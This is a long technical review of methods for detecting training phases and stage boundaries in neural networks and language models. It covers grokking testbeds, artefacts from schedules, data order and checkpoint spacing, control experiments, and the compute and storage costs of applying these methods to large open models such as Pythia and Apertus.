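*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* compares 53 measures that can be computed from a model's weights, representations or outputs without knowing the task. It fits Gaussian HMMs to the measures' trajectories and assesses how well the HMMs recover the training phases. The two settings are modular addition and a new multilingual version of it, in which each language's share of the data controls how much successive transitions overlap. Networks tend to grok sooner with more data, so the transitions should overlap less when the shares differ more.

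Recovery got worse for all 53 measures once the transitions overlapped. Prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the LLC were most consistently among the best. Prediction entropy measures how uncertain the model's answers are. With 113 possible answers, it is 4.73 nats if the model gives them all equal probability and 0 if it gives one answer all the probability. PCA effective dimension, like RankMe, estimates how many directions the activations occupy.

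With 53 measures, some would do well in any one setting by chance. If they were all equally good and independent, and "top" meant the best five, an average of about 0.5 measures would make the top five in both settings by chance. Consistent success is therefore better evidence than a single high score. But many of the measures are probably correlated, which makes it more likely that several would do well together by chance.

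A high rank doesn't guarantee that a measure works well. All 53 measures got worse under overlap, so even the best may still miss many transitions. Prediction entropy may also have an advantage because it is computed from the model's outputs. If the reference dates depend on accuracy, an output measure is likely to follow them more closely than a measure of the weights. A measure that recovers real transitions well can also give false alarms. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that, in experiments that varied the architecture, the entropy of the representations collapsed without grokking in some fully connected networks. That entropy is closely related to effective dimension.

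The result for validation accuracy may be the most informative. Accuracy shows fairly directly what the model has learned, yet an HMM fitted to it still recovered overlapping transitions less well. The paper takes this as a hint that the HMM framework itself is limited. The drop for the other measures may therefore be due as much to the HMM as to the measures. Running a changepoint search on the same trajectories would help separate the two effects.

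### Why overlap is hard

Two transitions that overlap can look like one. Suppose a model learns two skills, and its accuracy on each rises along an S-shaped curve like the one in the first section, with midpoints at steps 5,000 and 6,000. The average of the two accuracies has a single steepest point, at step 5,500, so a detector that marks the steepest slope would report one transition, 500 steps from each true midpoint. The slope has two separate peaks only if the midpoints are more than about 1,320 steps apart.

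When one transition begins before the previous one ends, there is no plateau between them, so an HMM may divide the readings arbitrarily, as it does with a steady drift.

Plotting accuracy separately for each skill would recover both dates in this example. An analyst who doesn't know the skills could first cluster the per-example losses, but this works less well when the curves are close together.

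The LLC did not separate two transitions in a small test of this kind. In *Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking*, a student project, a one-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 113 at the same time. Addition made up 30% to 70% of the 16,900 training problems. The two operations grokked at different times when their shares were unequal, and the student expected the LLC to show two stages. Instead, it rose during memorisation and then fell once, across both transitions. The fall began earlier when the shares were more uneven, which fits the faster grokking of the more common operation.

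Frequent loss spikes made the LLC estimates noisy, and this noise could have hidden a small second drop. The student also notes that the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. Still, the result fits the larger comparison, in which the LLC was among the best measures but, like the others, got worse under overlap.

Transitions can also overlap in experiments that weren't designed to make them overlap. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trains transformers to complete facts about algebraic groups and tests each skill at every checkpoint. The models learned some skills in sharp transitions, including copying answers and recognising which symbols could be valid answers. Later skills, such as inferring the identity element and ruling out answers, developed gradually and together. The paper suggests that these later skills build on copying. This later period may have no sharp transition dates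 for a detector to recover, even though the tests show that the models are learning.

### What small testbeds can't show about language models

A language model probably learns far more skills than any of these networks, and many of them at the same time. Even the multilingual task involves only one kind of skill, repeated across languages. A detector's score on isolated transitions is therefore likely to overstate how well it would detect transitions in a language model.

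False alarms are another reason for caution. Researchers usually choose testbeds because transitions occur in them, but most stretches of a long pretraining run may contain no sharp transition. Suppose a detector finds 90% of transitions and raises a false alarm in 5% of the stretches without one. If half of all stretches contain a transition, 95% of its detections are correct. If 2% do, only 27% are correct. Controls that never grok, like those in Xu's experiments, help estimate the false-alarm rate for small networks, but the rate could be quite different for a language model.

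Training conditions also differ. Grokking follows the memorisation of a small, repeated dataset, whereas language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times. A measure that relies on the weights shrinking after memorisation may therefore detect nothing in a language model's training run. The exact transition times from linear networks cannot be carried over either. Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions to describe some nonlinear networks well only early in training, while those networks are still approximately linear.

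Failures on small testbeds are easier to interpret than successes. If a general-purpose detector can't find well-separated transitions in a small network with frequent checkpoints and little noise, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. This doesn't apply to every method. For example, a method that measures individual attention heads can't be tested on a linear network, which has none.

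Induction heads are the best-known test case in real language models, but the dates when they form come from probes and depend on the convention used. Researchers could also plant a skill, for example by mixing modular addition into ordinary text, and date it by accuracy on sums left out of training. The detector would then have to find this transition among everything else the model was learning. If one token in 1,000 were the answer to a sum modulo 113, going from random guessing to certainty would lower the overall loss by only about 0.005 nats per token. A planted skill might still be learned more abruptly than most natural ones, so a detector should at least be able to find it, but that wouldn't prove it can find the others.

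## Which boundaries come from the training schedule, data order or checkpoint spacing?

Some boundaries exist only in the measurements. The model changes smoothly, but unevenly spaced checkpoints or a change in the text being scored bends the measured curve, and measuring the same checkpoints differently removes the bend. In other cases the schedule changes the weights themselves and may make the model learn something earlier or later. An analyst then usually needs another training run with a different schedule to find out what the schedule contributed.

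### Learning rate and batch size

During warm-up the learning rate rises linearly, so updates tend to get larger until warm-up ends. Any measure of how far the model moves between checkpoints can therefore peak around then, whatever the model is learning. Van der Wal and colleagues saw such a peak in Pythia. They trained classifiers for seven linguistic tasks on each checkpoint's activations and measured the angle between classifiers from neighbouring checkpoints. The angle roughly followed the learning rate, peaking at about step 2,000 and then falling until the end of training.

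Lowering the learning rate can make the loss drop. Noise in the gradients keeps the weights jittering around their best values, and smaller steps reduce the jitter. For the loss ½ax² with gradient noise of variance s², the jitter adds about ηs²/4 to the average loss, where η is the learning rate. With s² = 40, cutting η from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces this added loss from 0.1 to 0.01. The predictions improve, but the model hasn't necessarily learned anything new. Sharpness also shifts, because its stability limit depends on the learning rate.

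The effect should be easiest to see with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly over the last 10–20% of steps. Pythia's learning rate follows half a cosine wave down to 10% of its peak. By step 20,000 it has fallen by only about 4%, so decay is an unlikely cause of earlier boundaries. It falls fastest near step 72,000, and a metric that only tracked the learning rate would also change fastest there. The third change of state in van der Wal and colleagues' HMMs comes between steps 58,000 and 73,000, depending on model size. The schedule could explain it, but so could a steady drift that the HMM divided into separate states.

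Engineers also change the batch size during training. For the language model *EngGPT2* (2026), they doubled it from 1,024 to 2,048 sequences after 19,076 steps. If the loss is proportional to the number of tokens seen raised to the power −0.1, its slope against steps on log-log axes would jump from −0.1 to −0.2 at the switch and then drift back toward −0.1. Plotting the loss against tokens removes this kink. The noise in the logged loss would also fall by a factor of about 1.4, because each reading averages twice as many sequences, and a changepoint search that looks for changes in variance could report that drop as a boundary. The larger batch also affects training itself, since it halves the variance of the gradient noise and so reduces the jitter.

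Differences between runs cause similar problems. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that three models in the suite's first release trained on 4 million tokens per step and the others on 2 million, so boundaries at the same step would have come after different amounts of data. The learning rate also fell to zero in the two largest models but only to 10% of its peak in the others. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite to remove both differences.

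### Data mixture and data order

Switching the data mixture changes the training loss even if the weights stay the same. If code has an average loss of 1 nat per token and web text 3, raising the share of code from 10% to 40% lowers the average from 2.8 to 2.2. Measuring every checkpoint on one fixed set of texts removes this effect, but not the effect of what the model then learns from the extra code, which is a real change whose timing the engineers chose. Such switches are common in large runs. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* mentions mixture changes during Llama 3's training and a later stage of OLMo 2's training with a larger share of high-quality sources.

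The same paper tests whether stages depend on data order. It trains Pythia models on one fixed set of samples in four orders: shuffled, or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. It fits a single five-state HMM to the 14M models from all four orders. All the runs go through the same phases in the same sequence, but data order changes how long they spend in each and so moves the boundaries. Models trained in order of word frequency stay longer in phase P2, and those trained on the other two sorted orders stay longer in P3.

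This is good evidence that the phases don't depend on one particular data order, but weaker evidence that they reflect learning, because all the runs use the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. If the schedule drives the weight metrics, runs with different data orders should still pass through the same states. Varying the schedule while keeping the data fixed would test this.

Sorting also changes when the model trains on each source. When the data is sorted by word frequency, code from GitHub comes mostly early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of these sources from that of word difficulty.

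One late change did depend on data order. In shuffled runs of models with up to 160 million weights, the singular values of the output matrix became much more unequal late in training, and the loss began to rise. Runs on verb-sorted data had no such jump. When a model with 31 million weights saw the sorted data in reverse, its singular values became unequal earlier and to a greater extent than in the original order, but to a lesser extent than with shuffling. An analyst with only shuffled runs might have mistaken the jump for a normal stage in the development of small models.

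### Repeated data, restarts and loss spikes

Training loss can drop when a run starts a second pass through its data, because the model remembers some of the texts, while the loss on new text continues as before. The Pythia suite has two versions that can be compared to check for this effect. One was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large English text collection, without completing a full pass. The other was trained on a deduplicated copy of 207 billion tokens, so its second pass began near step 99,000. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass harmed benchmark scores. If a boundary near step 99,000 appears only in the deduplicated models, repetition is the likely cause.

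Restarting training can also cause abrupt changes. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), a model that resumed training without a gradual learning-rate warm-up had a chaotic phase, with a loss spike in the first iterations. The length of the warm-up made little difference to performance after 50 billion tokens. Discarding Adam's running averages at a restart may also make training erratic, because a single unusual gradient can dominate the new averages.

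Logs don't always record these events. Biderman and colleagues report that when training diverged for BLOOM, another open language model, its developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the data involved, which caused small, undocumented differences in data order. An analyst who found a boundary there might be unable to link it to the restart.

Still, an analyst shouldn't dismiss a boundary just because it coincides with a loss spike, since the two unusual Pythia-410M runs had spikes and also ended with low accuracy.

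### A break caused by checkpoint spacing

Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every multiple of 1,000 up to 143,000. Suppose the loss is exactly 4t^(−0.1), a smooth curve with no transitions:

| Checkpoints | Fall in loss | Fall per doubling of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
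| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.074 | 0.127 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 0.051 | 0.123 |

The fall per checkpoint nearly halves after step 2,000, although the curve doesn't bend there. The break appears at 2,000 rather than 512 because the step count still roughly doubles at each of the two checkpoints after 512. Dividing each fall by the logarithm of the ratio between its two step counts, as in the last column, removes the break.

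A quantity that moves the same distance at every training step also shows a break in the same place. Its change between neighbouring checkpoints grows until step 2,000 and is constant afterwards, because the gaps between checkpoints widen until then and stay at 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues also compute their angles by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, so spacing may account for part of their peak at step 2,000.

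Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make a gradual change look like a step. Biderman and colleagues report a phase change after step 65,000, when accuracy in the larger models begins to depend on how often the relevant terms appear in the training data. Their checkpoints were 26,000 steps apart, so the timing is uncertain by about that much. Their multiplication results look gradual. In the 12B model, given four worked examples, the accuracy gap associated with term frequency grew from 13 points at step 13,000 to 29, 47, 58 and 72 at the next four checkpoints.

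Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, study how training on one example affects the loss on another, and expect this influence to peak at transitions. The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show such peaks clearly, so the researchers retrained the 14M model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

### Warm-up and induction heads in Pythia

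Pythia's warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, or 1% of the run. Van der Wal and colleagues place its end at about step 2,000, the first checkpoint after warm-up finishes. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to Pythia steps 1,190 to 2,380. The end of warm-up, the formation of induction heads and the break in checkpoint spacing may therefore all fall between steps 1,000 and 2,400, a range that contains only two checkpoints.

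*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models it examines. This agreement doesn't show whether the timing comes from learning itself or from the training setup, because the models share their warm-up, batch size and checkpoint steps. The paper also finds that heads carrying a compact description of the task a prompt demonstrates appear at around step 16,000. The learning rate is still within about 3% of its peak then, so the schedule is a less likely explanation for their timing. Both step numbers are rough because the paper uses only eight checkpoints per model.

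Changing the length of warm-up would help. Suppose induction heads form at step 1,200 with the normal warm-up, and an analyst halves it to 715 steps:

- If the heads form at a fixed point in the warm-up, they should now appear at step 600.
- If they depend on the sum of the learning rates so far, they should appear at about step 860.
- If they depend only on the amount of data seen, they should still appear at step 1,200.

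Pythia's usual checkpoints couldn't distinguish the first two outcomes, because steps 600 and 860 both lie between 512 and 1,000.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that the unembedding matrix in the public Pythia models reorganises between steps 512 and about 1,600. Their score combines six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints. To check that the six didn't peak together by chance, they shifted each measure in time separately and recalculated the score. This is a good test for coincidence, but a wide gap between checkpoints could raise all six at once, and shifting them separately wouldn't reveal that.

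They also trained 31M-parameter models on Pythia's data. Halving the warm-up to 715 steps did not change when the reorganisation happened, which counts against warm-up as the cause. However, this was a single run, they analysed only 16 of its checkpoints, and the result concerns the unembedding matrix rather than induction heads.

The learning rate can affect when a real change in behaviour occurs. In the same set of runs, raising only the unembedding matrix's learning rate made the matrix develop earlier. The models' answers then reflected information that a classifier could already find in their activations sooner, while the final loss barely changed.

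### Log time or linear time?

The choice of time axis can make gradual learning look like a transition. Suppose a model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−t/5,000) of a skill by step t. On a linear axis, learning is fastest at the start and slows steadily. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve is S-shaped. It is almost flat up to step 500 (10% learned), steepest at step 5,000 (63%), and nearly flat again by step 20,000 (98%). A linear network with a single weight matrix learns this way.

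A linear time axis instead compresses early training. The first 1,000 steps of Pythia take up 0.7% of the axis, so everything that happens in them looks like one jump at the start. A curve's maxima and minima fall at the same steps on both axes, but its steepest point and sharpest bend may not. An analyst who dates a boundary by the steepest point or sharpest bend should therefore try both axes.

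Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition visible without a log axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, using five seeds and 600 epochs. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the plays. They report sudden changes in several word statistics at epochs 230 to 250, but none in the loss. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply.

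The change appears in linear time, so the log axis didn't cause it, but the way the text was generated could have. The default method always chose the most likely character, so the output can change suddenly when a gradual shift in probabilities makes a different character the most likely.

The main statistics are also less independent than Hong and Hong suggest. They counted correct words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by the mean. They interpret a ratio below 1, the value for random, independent events, as a sign of regular structure. But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the variance is 21p(1 − p) and the mean is 21p, so the ratio is 1 − p. For incorrect words it is p. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Hong and Hong observed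 ratios moving in these directions and took this as a sign of reorganisation, but better spelling alone would produce the same pattern.

The timing of the transition is also uncertain. The paper describes epoch 300 as approaching the transition and epoch 350 as within it, although the statistics changed most sharply before epoch 250. It acknowledges that generating text differently might move the transition, and that its experiments cover only one architecture and one dataset.

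### Stages in a random walk

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Researchers often apply it to the weights at successive checkpoints and plot the run's path along the first two or three directions. A bend in the path can look like the start of a new stage.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk produces such bends too. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on these distances, so all such walks look nearly the same. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

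cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the total variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component has 61% of the variance and the second 15%, so a two-dimensional plot seems to capture most of the run.

The first component is flat at both ends of the walk and steepest halfway through, like a single transition between two plateaus. The second reverses direction at the halfway point, which gives the two-dimensional plot the shape of a parabola. The third reverses direction one-third and two-thirds of the way through, and could be mistaken for three stages. None of these points corresponds to an event, since every step follows the same rule.

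Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this prediction with the training of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. The paths strongly resembled those of a random walk, but the first component had more variance than predicted, as would happen if the walk also drifted in one direction. Over the whole run, the paths were more like a random walk whose steps shrink over time. Shrinking steps should move the turning points earlier, so learning-rate decay could also change the apparent stages.

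Smooth curves and turning points in a PCA plot aren't enough to show that a run has stages, because a random walk can produce them too. This doesn't mean that training is random. One check is to repeat the analysis on only the first half of the run. In a random walk, the turning point of the second component moves from the middle of the full run to the middle of the first half, whereas a bend caused by a real event should stay near the same step.

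### Control experiments

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Branch the run at a constant learning rate | Later changes in the learning rate as the cause | Effects of data and of measurement |
| Reshuffle the data | Particular batches or their order | Anything the runs still share, including the schedule |
| Resample the checkpoints | Uneven spacing | Events in the training itself |
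| Vary the smoothing | Turning points created by the smoothing | Spacing, schedule and data |
| Run the detector on simulated smooth series | Boundaries that the analysis creates from smooth change | Real effects of the schedule or data |

To branch a run, the analyst loads a checkpoint from before the boundary and continues training with the learning rate held constant. If the boundary disappears, the schedule probably caused it or affected when it occurred. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how language models extend properties from one member of a category to others, uses a similar control when comparing further training from different checkpoints. It trains every branch of the same model at one fixed rate, so that the results don't depend on each checkpoint's place in the original schedule. For Pythia-160M, this rate is half the original peak but five times the original final rate.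 Branches from late checkpoints therefore begin with a jump in the learning rate, which could itself cause a disturbance. Holding the rate at its value at the checkpoint avoids this jump.

Reshuffling works best when the mixture of sources stays constant. The ten Pythia seeds each have a different data order as well as different initial weights, so boundaries that recur at about the same step in all ten are unlikely to come from particular batches. But van der Wal and colleagues caution that the early changes of state may be too consistent across seeds to show whether they are linked to the formation of circuits. They suggest experiments that intervene in training instead.

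Resampling the checkpoints needs no new training if the run has enough of them. The analyst can run the analysis on evenly spaced steps, repeat it on steps that double each time, and see which boundaries appear in both. A boundary that comes from a change in spacing will disappear or move. If there are too few checkpoints near the boundary, the analyst has to retrain that part of the run and save more often, as Lee and colleagues did.

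Smoothing can produce turning points from noise alone. Smoothing independent noise with bell-shaped weights that have a standard deviation of 100 readings produces a turning point about every 260 readings. Doubling the standard deviation increases the spacing to about 510 readings. Boundaries whose spacing grows with the smoothing width in this way are probably noise. A real turning point should stay roughly in place until the smoothing is wide enough to flatten it.

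For a simulation, the analyst fits a smooth curve to the metric, adds noise with the same size and autocorrelation as the real noise, and samples the result at the real checkpoints. The analyst then runs the whole analysis on the simulated data and repeats the process several hundred times with new noise. If most of the simulated runs have a boundary near step 2,000, finding one there in the real run is no evidence of a transition. The smooth curve has to be simple, with no plateaus or kinks, because a flexible fit would copy a real transition into the simulation and make it look like an artefact. For PCA plots, the equivalent is a random walk whose steps have the same lengths as the real updates. For methods that fit flat segments, the simulated series should include the trend, since a steady decline is enough to produce false boundaries.

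## Can the methods be run on the largest pretraining runs?

Training figures for Apertus 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, can be used to estimate how much compute the methods would need. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that training the model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 million GPU hours, with each GPU processing 723 tokens per second at full scale. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, which only computes the predictions. Each GPU could therefore compute losses or activations for about 2,170 tokens per second.

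The table uses these speeds for any model of that size. The sample of 1 million tokens and the LLC settings are only examples. Each Hessian-vector product counts as five forward passes.

| Measurement | Work per checkpoint | GPU time per checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | read the log | none | none |
| Weight norms | two operations per weight | under a second, plus loading | mostly loading time |
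| Losses or activations | forward passes on 1 million tokens | 8 minutes | 16 hours |
| Sharpness | 10 Hessian-vector products on the same tokens | 6 hours | 33 days |
| LLC | 2,000 sampling steps on 100,000 tokens each | 77 hours | 400 days |

These estimates assume that every method uses the GPUs as efficiently as training does, which is optimistic. Even so, computing time is mainly a problem for outsiders. A developer could estimate the LLC at 1,000 checkpoints in about 77,000 GPU hours, or 1.3% of what Apertus 70B took to train. Estimating an LLC for each attention head would take far longer. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so a single checkpoint could take nearly 400,000 GPU hours at the same settings.

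Singular values need less arithmetic than the forward passes in the table, but GPUs compute them slowly. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 3.6 seconds for a full eigendecomposition of a matrix of size 4,000 on one AI chip. The time grows roughly with the cube of the size, so a matrix of size 8,192, the width of Apertus 70B, would take about 30 seconds. A checkpoint with several hundred matrices would take a few hours.

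### Storing the checkpoints

In 16-bit form each weight takes two bytes, so a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 GB and 1,000 checkpoints of it take 140 TB. Downloading them at 100 MB per second would take 16 days. The files may be larger. The main branch of IFM's *K2-V2* repository, which holds another 70-billion-weight model, takes 290 GB, about what the weights would need in 32-bit form.

Continuing a run from a checkpoint, for example to test whether the learning-rate schedule caused a boundary, also requires the optimiser's state. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, usually in 32-bit form and alongside a 32-bit copy of the weights. Together these add 840 GB per checkpoint, which brings the total for 1,000 checkpoints to nearly a petabyte.

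Developers already save their models often because hardware fails. The Apertus engineers saved every 250 steps, and each save took a few seconds. Training on 15 trillion tokens at the full batch size of 16.8 million tokens would produce about 3,600 saves, and their 16-bit weights would take up 500 TB. The supercomputer they used has 100 PB of hard-disk storage, so lack of space alone would not have forced them to delete any.

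Even saving every 250 steps may be too infrequent early in training. At that batch size, 250 steps cover 4.2 billion tokens, while Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within a window of 2.5 billion. If they formed over the same range of tokens in a larger run, the whole transition would take about 150 steps and could fall between two saves.

### Measuring during training

The most efficient way to get closely spaced measurements is to take them while the model is already in memory. The losses on 1 million fixed tokens take up 4 MB, so 1,000 sets of them fit in 4 GB. Weight norms take up almost no space. But the analyst has to choose the measurements in advance and can't apply a new probe later. A reasonable compromise is to record such measurements often and save the weights less often, with extra saves early in the run.

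Random projection avoids storing full weight updates but introduces some error, which averaged 5.7% on GPT-2 with 100 numbers per update. The program can regenerate the random directions from a seed instead of storing them.

Directions that take less compute to find can also replace the Hessian's eigenvectors. In the addition experiment with POLCA, random directions recovered the carry skill nearly as well as the eigenvectors did, but they revealed far fewer hidden breakthroughs. Other directions that take little compute, such as those of recent updates, would be worth testing before computing Hessians for a large model.

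Sometimes a smaller calculation gives the exact answer. Huang and colleagues study the product of an attention head's query and key matrices, which determines where the head attends. In a model with a width of 8,192 and heads of size 128, this product has 67 million entries. But its change between two checkpoints has at most 256 nonzero singular values, which can be computed from a 256 × 256 matrix. On matrices of size 4,000, they found the smaller calculation 29 times faster than the full one, with a relative difference of about 2 in 10 million.

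### The Hessian of a 70-billion-weight model

Hessian-vector products are hard to compute on large models because of memory as well as time. The program has to differentiate the loss, take the dot product of the gradient with the chosen vector, and differentiate the result. The second differentiation requires a record of how the gradient was computed, which the usual software for splitting a large model across GPUs discards to save memory.

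*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) avoids this by placing whole layers on different GPUs and keeping the record. Granziol used this method to estimate the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek, on a single machine with eight GPUs. However, only one GPU works at a time, so the 33 days in the table could become most of a year on eight GPUs.

Memory also limits the Lanczos method, which normally keeps all its earlier vectors. For this model each vector would take 280 GB in 32-bit form, so HessFormer keeps only the most recent ones. Without the older vectors, rounding errors make the method find the same eigenvalue repeatedly. Granziol saw several of these "ghosts" after 25 iterations on a smaller model, and therefore used only 10 for most of the 70-billion-weight runs and 4 for one. Ten iterations from one starting vector give at most 10 estimates, while the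 paper's introduction mentions hundreds of leading eigenvalues. Ten may be enough to follow the sharpness, but not to count the sharp directions.

The results also depend on the data. The large model had strongly negative eigenvalues, down to about −82,000 on a sample of Wikipedia text, which Granziol finds surprising in a trained model. In Pythia-12B, negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample of its training data, but not with a larger sample of other text. Checkpoints are therefore comparable only when measured on the same examples. Granziol applied HessFormer only to finished models, so the paper shows the measurement is feasible at this size but doesn't locate any stages.

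### Two diagnostics for larger runs

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) measure two spectra on a fixed set of held-out texts, in models with up to 3.57 billion weights. One is the spectrum of the activations' covariance, summarised by how steeply its eigenvalues fall over a range of ranks. The other comes from the gradients on single texts. To save memory, they compute these gradients for one weight matrix at a time, by default one in the last attention layer.

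They found that models trained with different batch sizes had different activation spectra even when their losses were equal. The slope early in training also predicted which batch size would need the fewest tokens to reach a target loss. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers. The evidence from the larger models is weaker than the 0.95 suggests, because the 36-layer comparison covers only four batch sizes, and four values fall into a perfect order by chance one time in 24.

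*Spectral Lens* compares runs and predicts their efficiency, but doesn't divide a run into stages. A changepoint method could use the same spectra, but the batch-size result suggests a confound. If engineers change the batch size partway through a run, that alone may make the activation spectrum drift towards a different shape.

Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, measure which patterns of error the model is currently correcting. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one output would change another. Patterns with large eigenvalues are easy to correct. For plain gradient descent on the full dataset,

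squared gradient length = loss scale × network scale × spectral position

The loss scale is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs, and the network scale is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues. Spectral position is a weighted average of the eigenvalues divided by their sum, where the weights are how much of the loss gradient lies along each pattern. If an easy pattern has eigenvalue 9 and a hard one has eigenvalue 1, the spectral position is 0.9 when the loss gradient lies entirely along the easy pattern and 0.1 when it lies entirely along the hard one. The other three quantities come from gradients alone, so dividing them gives the spectral position without computing the kernel, which would be far too large for a language model.

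Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on language models with up to 134 million weights. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and further in larger models. In models trained to predict pixels, it sometimes dropped suddenly, which they interpret as the representations reorganising. These drops would be natural candidates for stage boundaries, but the paper mentions them only in a footnote and gives no rule for deciding when they occur.

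The measurement schedule would also limit how precisely transitions can be dated. Each measured step takes 22 extra forward and backward passes, so they measured only 801 of the 66,116 steps in the language-model runs. Those measurements added an estimated 27% to the computation. They were grouped into 24 windows of 50 steps, spaced evenly in log time. If the windows span the whole run, the gap between the last two is about 25,000 steps, long enough to contain an entire transition.

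The same number of measurements would add relatively little overhead to a longer run. In a run of 1.25 million steps, measuring 801 steps would add about 1.4%. An analyst could therefore measure many more windows, but nobody has yet shown that the method works efficiently on a model split across many machines.

### Monitoring for faults

Developers of large models monitor their runs closely, usually for signs that training will become unstable. They can use the same measurements to detect stage boundaries, which are changes in what a healthy model is learning.

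Huang and colleagues built two fault monitors and tested them on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights. The model's router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so each token uses only about 1 billion of the weights.

Their first monitor checks for biased rounding errors in FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention. Biased errors push the weights in similar directions at every step, so their total effect after n steps grows in proportion to n, while that of random errors grows only with √n. The recent weight changes should therefore become concentrated in a few directions. The monitor measures this concentration in the weight changes over the last 500 steps and in their effect on the query-key product.

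To test it, the researchers reduced the numerical precision of part of the attention calculation. In the most severe case, the loss began to rise at about step 19,000. At step 15,000, the loss was still falling and accuracy on a reading test was still improving. But the stable rank of the recent weight changes, a measure of how evenly they spread over different directions, was already down to 51% of its value in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights themselves was still at 96%.

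The second monitor tracks the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, which falls when the probability is concentrated on one expert. With 128 experts, the maximum is 4.85 nats. Without a loss term to balance the experts, higher learning rates made the entropy fall earlier and further. The two monitors responded to different problems. At step 15,000 of the faulty attention run, the query-key measure was about 13% below normal, but the router's entropy had changed by less than 0.6%.

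This is good evidence that internal measurements can reveal a fault before the loss does. But the warning depends on comparison with a healthy run, because a healthy model's weight changes can also be concentrated in a few directions. A developer training one very large model has no healthy copy to compare it with. The paper also gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate.

Xu treats a collapse of recent updates onto one direction as a sign of grokking, whereas Huang and colleagues treat a similar concentration as a sign of numerical error. An analyst who sees such a pattern in a large run would need other evidence, such as changes in per-example losses, to tell whether it reflects learning or numerical error.

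### What developers disclose

According to Huang and colleagues, large training runs detect or diagnose instability by tracking gradient and weight norms, attention entropy, the largest attention scores and the similarity of router weights. These measurements could also help locate stages, but Huang and colleagues do not describe using them for that.

Developers sometimes change a run in response to its metrics. *K2-V2* (2025), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, reports that the loss and weight norm barely changed once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team held the rate at that level for the rest of pretraining. An analyst could easily mistake the resulting bend in these metrics for a stage in the model's development. Software can also create false signals. The Apertus engineers had to remove a feature that caused spurious training metrics late in pretraining.

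The K2 Team describes the training dynamics of frontier models as increasingly a "black box". Without logs or intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can't apply these methods to such models, whatever the developers may be measuring internally.

### The open checkpoints

Open models give outsiders more checkpoints to analyze. *OLMo* (2024) released over 500 intermediate checkpoints, at intervals of 1,000 steps, for models with up to 7 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first stage of training for two larger successors, OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B, used 6.5 trillion and 5.5 trillion tokens respectively. *How2Everything* (2026) tested eight pretraining checkpoints of each, the earliest from steps 7,000 and 6,000 respectively. These are enough to follow gradual improvement, but not to date early transitions.

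Some open runs also have 65 to 70 billion weights. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* provides intermediate checkpoints on separate branches of its repository, and the K2 Team describes its release as including the full training history. The earlier *LLM360 K2* (2025), on a 65-billion-weight model, released logs of loss spikes and the exact sequence of training data for each checkpoint. LLM360's *k2-gallery* contains results from 120 checkpoints. The data sequence is especially useful because an analyst with enough computing power could retrain a short stretch and save checkpoints more often.

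Some open releases don't help with stage detection. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints of a model with 16 billion weights from each major phase of training, such as pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning. The engineers chose the boundaries between these phases, and comparing the checkpoints shows what changed during each phase but not when.

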